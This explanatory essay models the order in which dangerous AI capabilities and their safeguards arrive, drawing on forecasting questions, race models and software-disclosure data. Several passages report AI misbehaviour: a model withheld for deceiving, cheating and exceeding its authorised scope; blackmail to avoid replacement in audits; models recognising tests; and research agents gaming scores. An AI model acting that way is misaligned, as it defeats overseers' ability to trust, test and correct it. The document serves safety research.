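| 14-day waiting period for every new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15% limit on capability research | About a year to an "intelligence explosion" |

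These figures also come from models, and other models give different results. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates that cutting the research share from 50% to 25% would lengthen the 18 months to only 22.1, because growing computing power makes up for much of the cut. In Gan's scenario, a 15% limit would delay the final AI by only about seven months.

At the fitted productivity, two or three more days of safety research at the usual share would remove about 0.7% of later hazard, while a year would remove 64%. Anthropic's delay can still help, because the company can use the six weeks to secure its weights. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post notes that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. In Gan's model, moving resources to safety speeds up learning even without a delay.

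Amodei and Lifland disagree most about how much time safety research needs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland replies that making them that small would take many years of slower development, much longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. In Gan's terms, they disagree about how productive safety research is. If the 5.8 halvings took five years of all-out work instead of 17.2 months, safety research would be 0.29 times as productive as the scenario assumes, about half the minimum needed to meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

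## The view that safeguards have no arrival date

Gan's model has no single arrival date for safety, but a regulator can still use it to work out when a company will know enough. On the most sceptical view, even that is impossible. In an online discussion, someone asked the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris whether people would solve the alignment problem before advanced AI arrived. Shlegeris compared this to asking whether engineers will solve the "rocket alignment problem" before they launch the first rocket to the moon. He thought the interesting question was whether that particular rocket gets there. Engineers might reach the moon without a method that works for every rocket, or have a good general theory and still miss because a valve sticks.

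Shlegeris also doubted that the goal should be to align the first AGI. Perhaps we should ask what share of the resources controlled by AI systems ends up serving human purposes. That share can rise and fall for as long as AI exists, so it has no arrival date.

A forecaster who accepts this view needs a different calculation. Instead of a date for the safeguard, each powerful AI system $i$ has a probability $q_i$ of causing a catastrophe, given that the earlier systems did not. Then

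$$P(\text{no catastrophe}) = (1 - q_1)(1 - q_2)\cdots(1 - q_n)$$

If people build 20 such systems and each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 18%. Safety research lowers each system's chance, $q_i$, but the formula has no term for the date when someone solves alignment.

### Partial and reversible safeguards

A safeguard that works for one model can fail for the next. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But the newer model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). Anyone who had recorded these safeguards as arriving with GPT-6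 Astra would have had to revise the entry within a month.

Paul Christiano, who invented the standard method of training AI from human feedback, expects something similar on a larger scale. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he predicts that better grading of models' work will help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach more than a 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence.

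A safeguard can also arrive at one company and not at others. Suppose three companies have the same dangerous capability and each independently adopts a filter with a hazard of 0.5 a year. On average, the first company adopts it after eight months and the last after three years and eight months. If attackers can use whichever model is unprotected, the capability remains available to them until the last company adopts the filter.

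Even a working safeguard helps only if people use it. In Froolow's exploratory model, a reliable test for misalignment could be enough if it arrived before dangerous capabilities, but *AI risk microdynamics survey* includes the objection that people might not trust the results and might deploy a misaligned AI anyway.

### Forecasts of a solution

Forecasters have tried to date the safeguard all the same. A question on the forecasting website Metaculus asks whether anyone will solve the control problem before the first AGI. The control problem includes alignment and other ways of keeping AI in check, such as restricting what it can do. Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines*, an essay written for a contest on the site, gives the forecast in April 2022 as 10%. By about September 2024 it was 1%, according to the page for Haifisch's *Will an oracle superintelligence be developed before a general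 superintelligence?*

The AGI half of this question has a fairly clear test. A single software system has to meet four criteria, one of which is passing as human in a text-based Turing test. In the second half of 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a median date of 3 September 2027 for this "weakly general" AI. The other half is whether the control problem "will be considered solved", as the essay puts it. That depends on opinion, and researchers disagree about what a solution would be.

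The deadline is also a problem because the question resolves as No if a solution comes after AGI but before superintelligence. This hardly mattered in April 2022, when forecasters expected about six months between the two. By 2026 their median forecast was 28 months, so a solution could come a year after AGI and still be in time for superintelligence.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, that would try to solve alignment for superintelligence within four years. Leike explains the plan in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). In another question, *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*, NMorrison (2023) asked whether OpenAI would announce success by 30 June 2027. Forecasters gave this a 1% chance in September 2025, and Metaculus still showed 1% in June 2026.

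As worded, this question depends on an announcement, so a premature claim of success might count even though a solution that OpenAI kept quiet would not. The betting site Manifold has a stricter question about superintelligence, *Will OpenAI publicly state that they know how to safely align*, with a deadline at the end of 2029. It resolves as Yes only if OpenAI says that it could start building a superintelligence immediately, using only its existing methods, and get a safe result. Traders gave this a 21% chance in 2025, though very few people had traded. The later deadline may explain some of the difference between the two estimates.

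Other question writers have struggled to decide who should judge success. In the comments on *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?*, traders argued over whether "core technical challenges" meant those OpenAI saw or those Yudkowsky saw. On *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research*, the creator called the criterion subjective and promised not to bet. *Will AGI create a consensus among experts* relies mainly on three leading AI models to judge whether at least 90% of leading developers agree on a safe plan, but such agreement wouldn't show that the plan works.

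The 1% forecasts are therefore weak evidence about how dangerous AGI will be. Forecasters may believe that alignment is very hard, or only that nobody will agree in time that it has been solved. Shlegeris's comparison suggests that the first AGI could be safe even if both questions resolve as No.

### The 2026 dispute over whether alignment is solved

By early 2026, some researchers thought existing methods were nearly good enough. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left an AI safety job in December because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In January David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut an estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The new figure assumed no further progress on alignment.

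Garriga-Alonso argued in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* that models mostly try to do what their developers want. In one experiment, an AI trader under pressure sometimes traded illegally on inside information. Instructions strongly discouraging this cut the rate to nearly 0%, while instructions strongly encouraging it raised the rate to nearly 100%. In another experiment, researchers trained a model against a lie detector and reduced its rate of lying from 25% to 5%. Garriga-Alonso was not fully convinced, but expected present tools to be enough.

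Leike, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, was also encouraged by the evidence, but called his post *Alignment is not solved*. He described current work as alignment "on easy mode", because people could still read and understand what models did. His colleague Evan Hubinger also judged most current models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He was most worried about training AI on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, where gathering money and power helps it succeed. In 2024 he had put the chance of catastrophe from such training at 20–25%. Developers had done little of it by November 2025, so the good behaviour of existing models was weak evidence of how models trained this way would behave.

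These researchers mostly agreed about the models they had and disagreed about stronger ones that nobody had built. This makes it hard to observe whether dangerous capabilities or safeguards arrive first. People can't fully test a safeguard meant for a superhuman model until that model exists, so they may learn only afterwards whether the safeguard was ready in time.

People can also agree on the size of the risk but disagree about whether it is low enough. Dalrymple's 5–8% was a great improvement on 40–50%, but Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that companies must make AI "millions of times safer" to reach the level of risk that people accept from nuclear reactors. According to Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), models are becoming more aligned, but not fast enough to keep up with the higher stakes that come with greater capability.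 If so, a safeguard can be good enough one year and fall short the next without getting any worse, as in Gan's model.

The dispute had not narrowed by the autumn. In an August debate recorded in gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky suggested that current human institutions could not align superintelligence, and the researcher Geoffrey Irving indicated that he strongly disagreed. 商傳媒's *AI安全承諾成挑戰 產業巨頭對風險認知現分歧* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of a report in *The Atlantic*, contrasts Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Huang dismissed fears about misalignment as made up and called safety an engineering problem, while Pachocki said that no lab had solved alignment.

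The results for GPT-6.1 Astra count against Garriga-Alonso's observation that each release seemed to cheat less. However, OpenAI found the problem in testing and withheld the model, which supports his other argument, that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from their mistakes.

### Measuring a safeguard against a named capability

Modellers can reply that "solving alignment" is a bad milestone, and that a test result can have a date even if a solution can't. Leike's preferred measure is automated auditing, in which an AI auditor tries to make a model misbehave in a given scenario, such as one where the model will soon be shut down unless it harms people. Another AI then judges the transcript. Anthropic also tracks "agentic misalignment", which includes blackmailing people to avoid being replaced. Leike reports that this fell to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released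 on 29 September 2025. A forecaster who had chosen that result as the milestone would have a clear date.

The data take a lot of work to maintain, because developers have to repeat the tests on every new model and check that it isn't behaving well only because it recognises a test. Anthropic removed one set of training data after finding that it had made Claude Opus 4.5 much better at recognising tests.

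A precise test may also miss the harm that matters. A model that never blackmails anyone might still send a police hotline false leads about a murder, which is one of the incidents 商傳媒 lists. Leike expects that once people can no longer understand what a model is doing, work on these scores will feel like optimising a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. Hubinger's partial answer is to build "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a known form of misalignment, and check whether safety methods detect or fix it. Researchers could put a date on such a success before a dangerous model arrived, but they would have to assume that naturally arising misalignment resembles the kind they created.

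### Levels instead of a single threshold

A model can also give a safeguard several levels, so that partial protection counts. Manifold's *How difficult will Anthropic say the AI alignment problem is?* uses optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios instead of a yes-or-no answer, but its creator warned that choosing the scenario might be subjective.

Levels also require many more hazards, one for each move between states. The four-state model has four moves. With three levels of capability and three of safeguard, there are nine states and 12 upward moves between neighbouring levels. If safeguards can also slip back a level, there are six more moves. Forecasters who already struggle to supply four hazards would then have to supply 18.

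Opinion surveys are easier to grade. Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029 will consider alignment* (2025) techniques sufficient asks for a percentage, so nobody has to declare the problem solved. The median forecast has moved a great deal:

| Date | Median forecast of the share | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 23.6% | 14 |
| July 2025 | 30.6% | 33 |
| September 2025 | 40.6% | 35 |
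| June 2026 | 19.8% | 37 |

With so few forecasters, a handful of people could have caused much of this movement. The question also measures confidence among experts, who could all be wrong.

A Metaculus question from 2022, about how the existential risk from AGI varies with the date it arrives, comes closest to Shlegeris's concern. Forecasters estimate the risk if AGI arrives in each of several periods, but the question leaves out whether anyone has solved alignment. It does not close until 2125.

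### Letting safeguards fail

In the four-state model, the world returns from "both" to "capability only" when a safeguard fails. Suppose this happens with a hazard of 0.25 a year, so a safeguard lasts four years on average once the capability exists. The other hazards are the same as in the earlier example with a catastrophe. The table gives the probability of a catastrophe within 20 years.

| Change | Safeguard never fails | Safeguard lasts four years on average |
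|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 41.6% |
| Early safeguard hazard doubled | 7.1% | 40.3% |
| Later safeguard hazard doubled | 5.5% | 29.0% |
| Safeguards last twice as long | – | 29.8% |

The sceptics are right that the first arrival matters less when safeguards can fail. Doubling the early hazard improves the order by the same amount in both columns, but in the second it lowers the 41.6% risk by only 1.3 percentage points. Faster repairs and longer-lasting safeguards help much more. The forecast also needs an end date, because a catastrophe eventually becomes certain at these constant hazards.

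Some reversals are easy to record. A Metaculus question on whether a leading AI lab would have no internal safety team in 2026 resolved as Yes. In June 2026, forecasters gave only a 28% chance that this would be true in 2030, so they expected such teams to return. But having a safety team falls far short of being protected against a particular capability.

The failure hazard is harder to estimate, partly because safeguards may fail when a new model arrives instead of at a steady rate. If each new model has a 5% chance of defeating a safeguard, five models a year give a hazard of about 0.26, close to the value in the table. To estimate that 5%, forecasters would need safety results for every model, including those that companies never release. According to Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, OpenAI confirmed that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra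 only after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it.

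## Whether the arrivals are independent

Separate forecasts of two dates do not determine how likely each event is to come first. Suppose that a safeguard and a capability are each equally likely to arrive in any of the next ten years. If the capability always arrives one year after the safeguard, or in year one when the safeguard arrives in year ten, the safeguard comes first 90% of the time. If the two are swapped, the safeguard comes first only 10% of the time, although the forecast for each date is the same. If the dates were independent, each event would come first 45% of the time, and both would arrive in the same year the other 10%.

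The earlier formula for the order of two arrivals assumes that they are independent. In AI, the same research tools can speed up both arrivals, and either arrival can change the hazard rate of the other.

### What first arrivals cannot show

We cannot tell whether the arrivals are dependent from data that record only which event came first and when, however much of it we collect. Tsiatis (1975) proved this for causes of death in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*. Each cause has an age at which it would kill an animal if nothing else could, and an experimenter sees only the earliest of these ages and its cause. Some set of independent ages would always produce exactly the same data, so a model with independent risks can fit perfectly even when the risks are strongly dependent.

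In Tsiatis's illustration, the probability that the first cause would strike after age $t_1$ and the second after age $t_2$ is

$$P(Y_1 > t_1,\ Y_2 > t_2) = e^{-0.1t_1 - 0.2t_2 - 0.02t_1t_2}$$

The last term links the causes, so a late date for one tends to go with an early date for the other. If only the first cause existed, 61% of animals would survive to age five. An analyst who assumed independence would calculate 47%, even with unlimited data.

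Forecasters can still compute the chance of each order from cause-specific hazards, but Tsiatis's result matters when they ask what would happen if a government blocked the capability. Bedford and Meilijson describe bounds that the statistician Peterson derived for this kind of question in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*. With hazards of 0.3 a year for the capability and 0.2 for the safeguard, there is a 37% chance that the safeguard comes first within five years and a 92% chance that at least one of them arrives in that time. If the government blocked the capability for those five years and changed nothing else, the chance of the safeguard arriving would be between 37% and 92%, or 63% if the arrivals are assumed to be independent.

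Extra information about each case can sometimes reveal the dependence. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) gives conditions under which it does so for two common families of models. For AI, that would require many comparable pairs of capabilities and safeguards that differed in funding, for example. Researchers can also observe safeguards that arrive second, which Tsiatis's experimenter could not. But a late safeguard may be a response to the capability, and its date is then weak evidence of when it would have arrived otherwise.

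### AI speeds up both kinds of research

If AI multiplies two constant hazards by the same factor $k$, the factor cancels:

$$P(\text{safeguard first}) = \frac{k h_S}{k h_S + k h_C} = \frac{h_S}{h_S + h_C}$$

Making all research four times faster would bring the median first arrival forward from 1.4 years to about four months, but the safeguard would still come first 40% of the time. This probability stays the same if the speedup factor varies over time or is unknown, as long as it is the same for the capability and the safeguard. An unknown factor makes the two arrival dates dependent, because both come early if AI turns out to help a lot. Ignoring this dependence usually causes a small error. If AI is equally likely to halve or double the speed of research, a forecaster who treats the dates as independent gets 42% instead of 40%.

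People disagree about how much AI already speeds up research, even within one company. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a poll of 130 research staff in March 2026, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Kwa (2026), of the evaluation group METR, concluded from the code figure that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, but some colleagues disagreed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic did not believe AI was doubling the speed of its AI research. These estimates may be compatible, because a researcher who writes code faster may still have to wait for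 computing power to run experiments.

AI's share of the work is easier to track than its effect on speed. By September, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from practically zero at the start of the year (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

To forecast the order, we need separate figures for safety and capability research. The best evidence on safety comes from experiments with a clear score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes one that tested whether a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model only matched its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two people reached 23% in seven days, and a team of Claude agents then reached 97% in five more days, at a cost of about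 $18,000. However, people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried a wider range of problems. Their agents looked for ways to train ten faults out of small models, including deception and giving in to jailbreaks. 28 experienced safety researchers also spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while each researcher received $150. The agents did no better when they started from a human idea.

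The comparison favours the agents because they could test and revise around 150 methods for each fault, while the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of the 1,601 monitored runs, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a better score by chance.

Both experiments had a score to improve, which much of alignment research lacks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that capability researchers can usually train a model, test it and try again. Alignment researchers can't safely release a dangerous model to see whether it misbehaves, so they have to judge what indirect tests imply. People make systematic mistakes in such judgements, and AI that learns from human approval may produce the mistakes that people are least likely to notice.

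This could change the order. Suppose AI makes easily checked work four times faster and leaves other work unchanged. If 90% of capability research is easy to check, it takes 0.9/4 + 0.1 = 0.325 of the original time, so it becomes 3.1 times faster. If only half of safety research is easy to check, it becomes 1.6 times faster. Multiplying the hazards by these speedups lowers the safeguard's chance of coming first from 40% to 26%. If AI did all the easily checked work instantly, the chance would fall to 12%. The 90% and 50% are invented, but capability research also speeds up sooner in the earlier forecast, where it becomes ten times faster before safety research does.

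Bowkis and colleagues also worry that a safeguard may only appear to have arrived. Researchers could combine many AI-written studies into a convincing safety assessment without realising that the studies share an error. If a fifth of the apparent safeguards were false, a 40% forecast that a safeguard comes first would be eight percentage points too high.

### Laws keep calendar time

A law usually takes effect on a fixed date, however fast research moves. A rule due in $D$ years comes before a capability with a constant hazard $h$ if the capability has not arrived by then:

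$$P(\text{rule first}) = e^{-hD}$$

If a rule is due in three years and the dangerous capability has a hazard of 0.3 a year, the probability that the rule arrives first is 0.41. If AI doubles the hazard to 0.6, the probability falls to 0.17, and legislators would have to bring the rule forward to 18 months from now to restore the original chance. A technical safeguard whose own hazard also doubled would be as likely to arrive first as before.

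The pace of AI progress has changed by nearly this much. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the length of tasks models can reliably complete doubles about every four months, down from every seven. After three years of the faster trend, models would complete tasks about 500 times as long as today's, which would take more than five years on the slower trend. If the capability's hazard rose in proportion, to 0.525 a year, the rule's chance of coming first would fall from 41% to 21%. Nobody knows whether hazards follow task length this closely, and many dangerous capabilities depend on more than task length.

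A one-year delay in the legislature lowers the rule's chance of coming first from 41% to 30% at the original hazard. Uncertainty about the hazard raises that chance. If the hazard is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, its average is still 0.3, but the rule comes first 48% of the time, because the lower hazard raises the rule's chance by more than the higher hazard reduces it.

### Safeguards that wait for a capability or an incident

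Legislators can write a rule that takes effect when a model passes a stated test, rather than on a fixed date. The rule's timing then depends on the pace of research, but the dangerous capability still arrives before the safeguard unless the test detects the danger early.

Date forecasts can hide dependence between the arrivals. Suppose that the capability has a hazard of 0.3 per year and that a rule always takes effect exactly three months after it arrives. Accurate forecasts would give medians of 2.3 years for the capability and 2.6 for the rule. Someone who treated the dates as independent would give the rule a 46% chance of coming first, when its real chance is zero. The four-state model avoids this error by giving the safeguard one hazard before the capability arrives and another afterwards.

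An incident involving a weaker model can prompt a safeguard in time. Suppose that such incidents have a hazard of 0.3 a year, and that the first one triples the safeguard's hazard from 0.2 to 0.6. Before any incident or arrival, the hazards add up to 0.8, so the safeguard happens next with probability 0.2/0.8, or 25%. An incident happens next with probability 0.3/0.8, and the safeguard then beats the capability with probability 0.6/0.9. Together these give

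$$\frac{0.2}{0.8} + \frac{0.3}{0.8} \times \frac{0.6}{0.9} = 0.50$$

The possibility of a warning raises the safeguard's chance from 40% to 50%.

An incident after the capability has arrived can only shorten the exposure gap. If the safeguard's hazard stays at 0.2 a year, the gap lasts five years on average. If serious incidents happen at a rate of 0.5 a year during the gap and the first one raises the safeguard's hazard to 1.0, the average gap falls to 2.1 years, though the incidents that shorten it may do great harm.

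There is little evidence on how strong this effect is. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок*, reports that the Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to pause some training. The company responded within about two months, but a legislature has to agree on a text and pass it, so one company's pause is a poor guide to how quickly a law would follow. An official also judged that the attack fell short of California's reporting threshold, so even a law already in force may not cover an incident that alarms the developer.

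Fear of losing to a rival can also weaken the response to an accident. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that when coming second seems infinitely bad, competitors will remove safeguards to move faster. An accident would not necessarily change that, because the reward for winning would remain.

### Competition between developers

Money and staff that a company devotes to speed are unavailable for safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom but slows the firm down. In the model, when more firms compete, each devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. In a model of arrival order, more competition would mean a higher hazard rate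 for the capability and a lower one for the safeguard.

Above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win, as Dziuda explains in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026). Extra resources always bring AGI forward, but below the critical number they can also lower the risk of doom by letting each firm pursue both speed and safety. Limiting computing power could therefore backfire when there are few firms and help when there are many.

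The model shows the direction of the effect but does not estimate its size from data. Gan gives numbers using the 18-month scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe. In this version, the companies compete for a prize that is easier to win by arriving early, and each always uses 5% of its computing power for safety.

| Companies | Share for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
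|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, with a prize that ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule sets the research share that is best for the three companies together. Gan chose the strength of the competition to make three companies spend 50% on research, so the table can't show that competition explains their real behaviour. The very low shares also depend on the model's payoffs, which include the value of finishing but no income from customers before then.

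In Gan's model, safeguards also affect capabilities. If safety research became 25% more productive and companies kept their old speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the companies would race faster in response, so it would fall only to 66%. Requiring every company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety would lower the probability to 54%, while the share for capability research would rise to 75%. On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan expects such audits to lower risk without slowing the race.

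The models disagree about how rivals respond when one company holds back. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that a credible commitment to move cautiously should make competitors slow down too. In Gan's model, small acts of restraint make rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with what a company keeps whether or not it wins, but speed up if the prize is relatively small.

Shared danger can also restrain competitors without any agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms in a setting where safety improves at a fixed rate that they can't change, and the hazard grows as the leading firm's capability moves further ahead of safety. If the hazard is low, only racing is stable. If it is intermediate, the firms may either race or pace themselves, and if it is high, only pacing is stable. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new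 capabilities for a time, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

In another model, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. When the suspicion is strong enough, both race until disaster. Faster detection of a rival's decision to stop does not always help, because it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

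The real record is just as mixed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites safety researchers who resigned from OpenAI and other laboratories in 2024, saying commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety. But in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed some of their work for safety reasons while rivals continued.

### Putting the links into a model

When something affects both events, the simplest model gives them a shared factor. For competition, each simulation run could draw one level of pressure, then multiply the capability's hazard by it and divide the safeguard's hazard by it. A pressure of 1.5 raises the capability's hazard from 0.3 to 0.45 and lowers the safeguard's from 0.2 to 0.13, so the safeguard comes first 23% of the time. If competition is weak and the pressure is 1/1.5, the safeguard comes first 60% of the time. The average of the two is 41%, close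 to the original 40%, so reporting only the average would hide how much the order depends on competition.

If one event can trigger another, the model needs hazards that change with the state, as in the example with incidents. A law with a fixed date can be scheduled in the simulation without a hazard, and the shared factor for research speed does not affect that date.

Modellers can also include hidden stages that both events depend on, such as the arrival of an AI that can run research projects by itself. Lindqvist (2022), in *Phase-type models for competing risks, with emphasis on identifiability issues*, studies models of this kind, in which a process moves through unseen stages until one of several events ends it. Different sets of stages can produce the same data. For a single event with three hidden stages, a full description seems to need 11 numbers, but the event's dates can determine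 at most five. Modellers therefore have to choose the stages using knowledge of how AI research works.

### Reporting an order when the link is unknown

A forecaster who has only the two date forecasts can still work out how much dependence could change the order. With annual hazards of 0.3 for the capability and 0.2 for the safeguard, there is a 70% chance that the capability has arrived after about four years and a 56% chance that the safeguard has. In at least 15% of histories, the capability has arrived by then and the safeguard has not. The safeguard could therefore come first in anywhere from 0% to 85% of histories, depending on how the arrivals are related. In the table, the date forecasts stay the same and only the dependence changes.

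| Dependence between the dates | Safeguard first |
|---|---|
| The safeguard always takes 1.5 times as long as the capability | 0% |
| This holds in half of histories, and the dates are independent in the rest | 20% |
| Independent | 40% |
| The earlier one date is, the later the other | 43% |
| The most favourable link possible | 85% |

The link between the two arrival dates that most favours the safeguard works like the ten-year example. In most histories the safeguard arrives shortly before the capability, and in the rest an early capability goes with a very late safeguard. A single correlation would summarise the link poorly, because dates that tend to move together can give either a very low or a very high chance that the safeguard comes first.

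Researchers in other fields report a range of probabilities when they don't know how events depend on each other. *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan* uses the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds because the dependence between the failure times of different organs is unknown. These bounds give the full range of joint probabilities consistent with a separate forecast for each event. In the AI example, they put the chance that neither event happens within five years between 0% and 22%, compared with 8% if the dates are independent.

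Ranges this wide reflect the uncertainty but may not help anyone decide. A forecaster can narrow them by choosing a specific link and finding the strength at which the decision would change. Suppose a government would delay the capability if the safeguard had less than a 25% chance of coming first. With the original hazards, the chance falls below 25% if AI speeds up capability research more than twice as much as safety research. In the earlier illustration, AI made capability research 3.1 times faster and safety research 1.6 times faster. That ratio of 1.9 is just under the threshold, so the government would not delay the capability.

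## What software security shows about measuring order

AI has no long record of capabilities and safeguards arriving from which forecasters could count how often each came first, but software security has a similar record. When someone finds a flaw in a program, its maintainers (the vendor) try to fix it before attackers use it. Most flaws that become public receive an identifier in a shared list called CVE, and Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, counted 89,749 new entries between January and October 2026. With so many cases, researchers can measure how often the fix comes first, but their results range from 30% to 99%, depending on which flaws they include and how they date the events.

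### Six events and 70 histories

Householder and Spring (2022), in *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?*, describe the history of a flaw as the order of six events:

- The vendor learns of the flaw.
- A fix is ready.
- Users install the fix.
- The public learns of the flaw.
- Someone publishes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw.
- Attacks begin.

Six events can happen in 720 orders. But a vendor can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about, and users can't install a fix that doesn't exist, which leaves 120. The model also assumes that vendors hear whatever the public hears, so if the public learns of a flaw first, the vendor learns of it next. It further assumes that publishing an exploit immediately makes the flaw public. These assumptions leave 70 possible histories, all listed in *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD*, part of the documentation of CERT/CC, a US centre that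 coordinates responses to software flaws.

CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* ranks histories using 12 preferences about the order of pairs of events, such as having a fix ready before attacks begin. One history is better than another if it satisfies all the same preferences and at least one more. This produces only a partial order, because some pairs of histories can't be ranked. For example, in one history, attacks begin before the vendor knows of the flaw, but a fix is ready before the public finds out. In another, the vendor knows before attacks begin but finishes the fix only after an exploit is public. Each can satisfy four preferences, including one that the other doesn't, so neither ranks above the other.

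The model includes only the order of events, so a fix that comes a day after the first attack counts the same as one that comes a year later.

### What luck alone would produce

A vendor with a good record may only have been lucky. CERT/CC's *A Random Walk through CVD States* estimates what luck would produce by assuming that every event that could happen next is equally likely. This is the exponential race described earlier, with the same hazard for each possible event.

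The first event can be any of four: the vendor learns of the flaw, the public learns of it, someone publishes an exploit, or attacks begin. The vendor hears about public news and published exploits immediately, so attacks begin before the vendor knows only if they are the first event. The vendor therefore knows before attacks begin in 75% of histories.

It is much harder for users to install a fix before the public learns of the flaw. The vendor has to learn of the flaw, prepare a fix and get users to install it. At each of these three steps, public news or a published exploit could come first. Attacks don't affect this calculation, because in the model they don't reveal the flaw to the public. That leaves one chance in three at each step:

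$$P(\text{fix installed before the public knows}) = \left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^3 = \frac{1}{27} \approx 3.7\%$$

A fix can be ready before attacks only if the vendor learns of the flaw in time, which has a probability of 75%. If the vendor does, the fix and the attacks are equally likely to come first, so the overall probability that the fix comes first is 37.5%.

CERT/CC's *Reasoning over Possible Histories* explains that the baseline gives equal chances to the possible next steps, instead of to the 70 histories, because each event in a real case depends on what has already happened. The public learns of the flaw before attacks in 59% of the histories, but the chance of this order is 67% under this baseline.

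### Measuring skill

The skill measure compares how often a good order happens with how often luck would produce it. CERT/CC's *Benchmarking CVD* gives the formula:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{observed frequency} - \text{frequency from luck}}{1 - \text{frequency from luck}}$$

The score is 1 if the good order always happens, 0 if it happens as often as it would by luck, and negative if it happens less often than that. Suppose two good orders each happen half the time. The score is 0.48 for "fix installed before the public knows" but −1 for "vendor knows before attacks", because luck alone would produce the second order more than half the time.

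CERT/CC's *Observing CVD in the Wild* applies the measure to 2,694 flaws that Microsoft patched between March 2017 and May 2020. The fix was ready before the public knew of the flaw in 97% of cases, and before any observed attack in 99%. The formula gives skill scores of 0.965 and 0.977. CERT/CC prints overall scores of 0.969 and 0.986, but these are observed frequencies, not corrected for luck. In a second set of 73,474 flaws, the public learned of the flaw before an exploit appeared in 98.4% of cases. By luck alone, this would happen in 50% of cases, so the skill score is 0.968. That score is probably too high, because the data include exploits from only two public collections, and some exploits may have appeared earlier elsewhere.

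The Microsoft result looks less impressive once we exclude flaws that attackers never use. Most flaws are in this group, and the fix counts as coming first for all of them. CERT/CC cites an estimate that only about 5% of flaws are both present in organisations' systems and known to have been exploited. If the same share applied to Microsoft, attackers would have used about 135 of its 2,694 flaws. They used 39 before a fix was ready, so the fix would have come first in 96 of the 135 cases, or 71%. The skill score would fall from 0.98 to 0.54.

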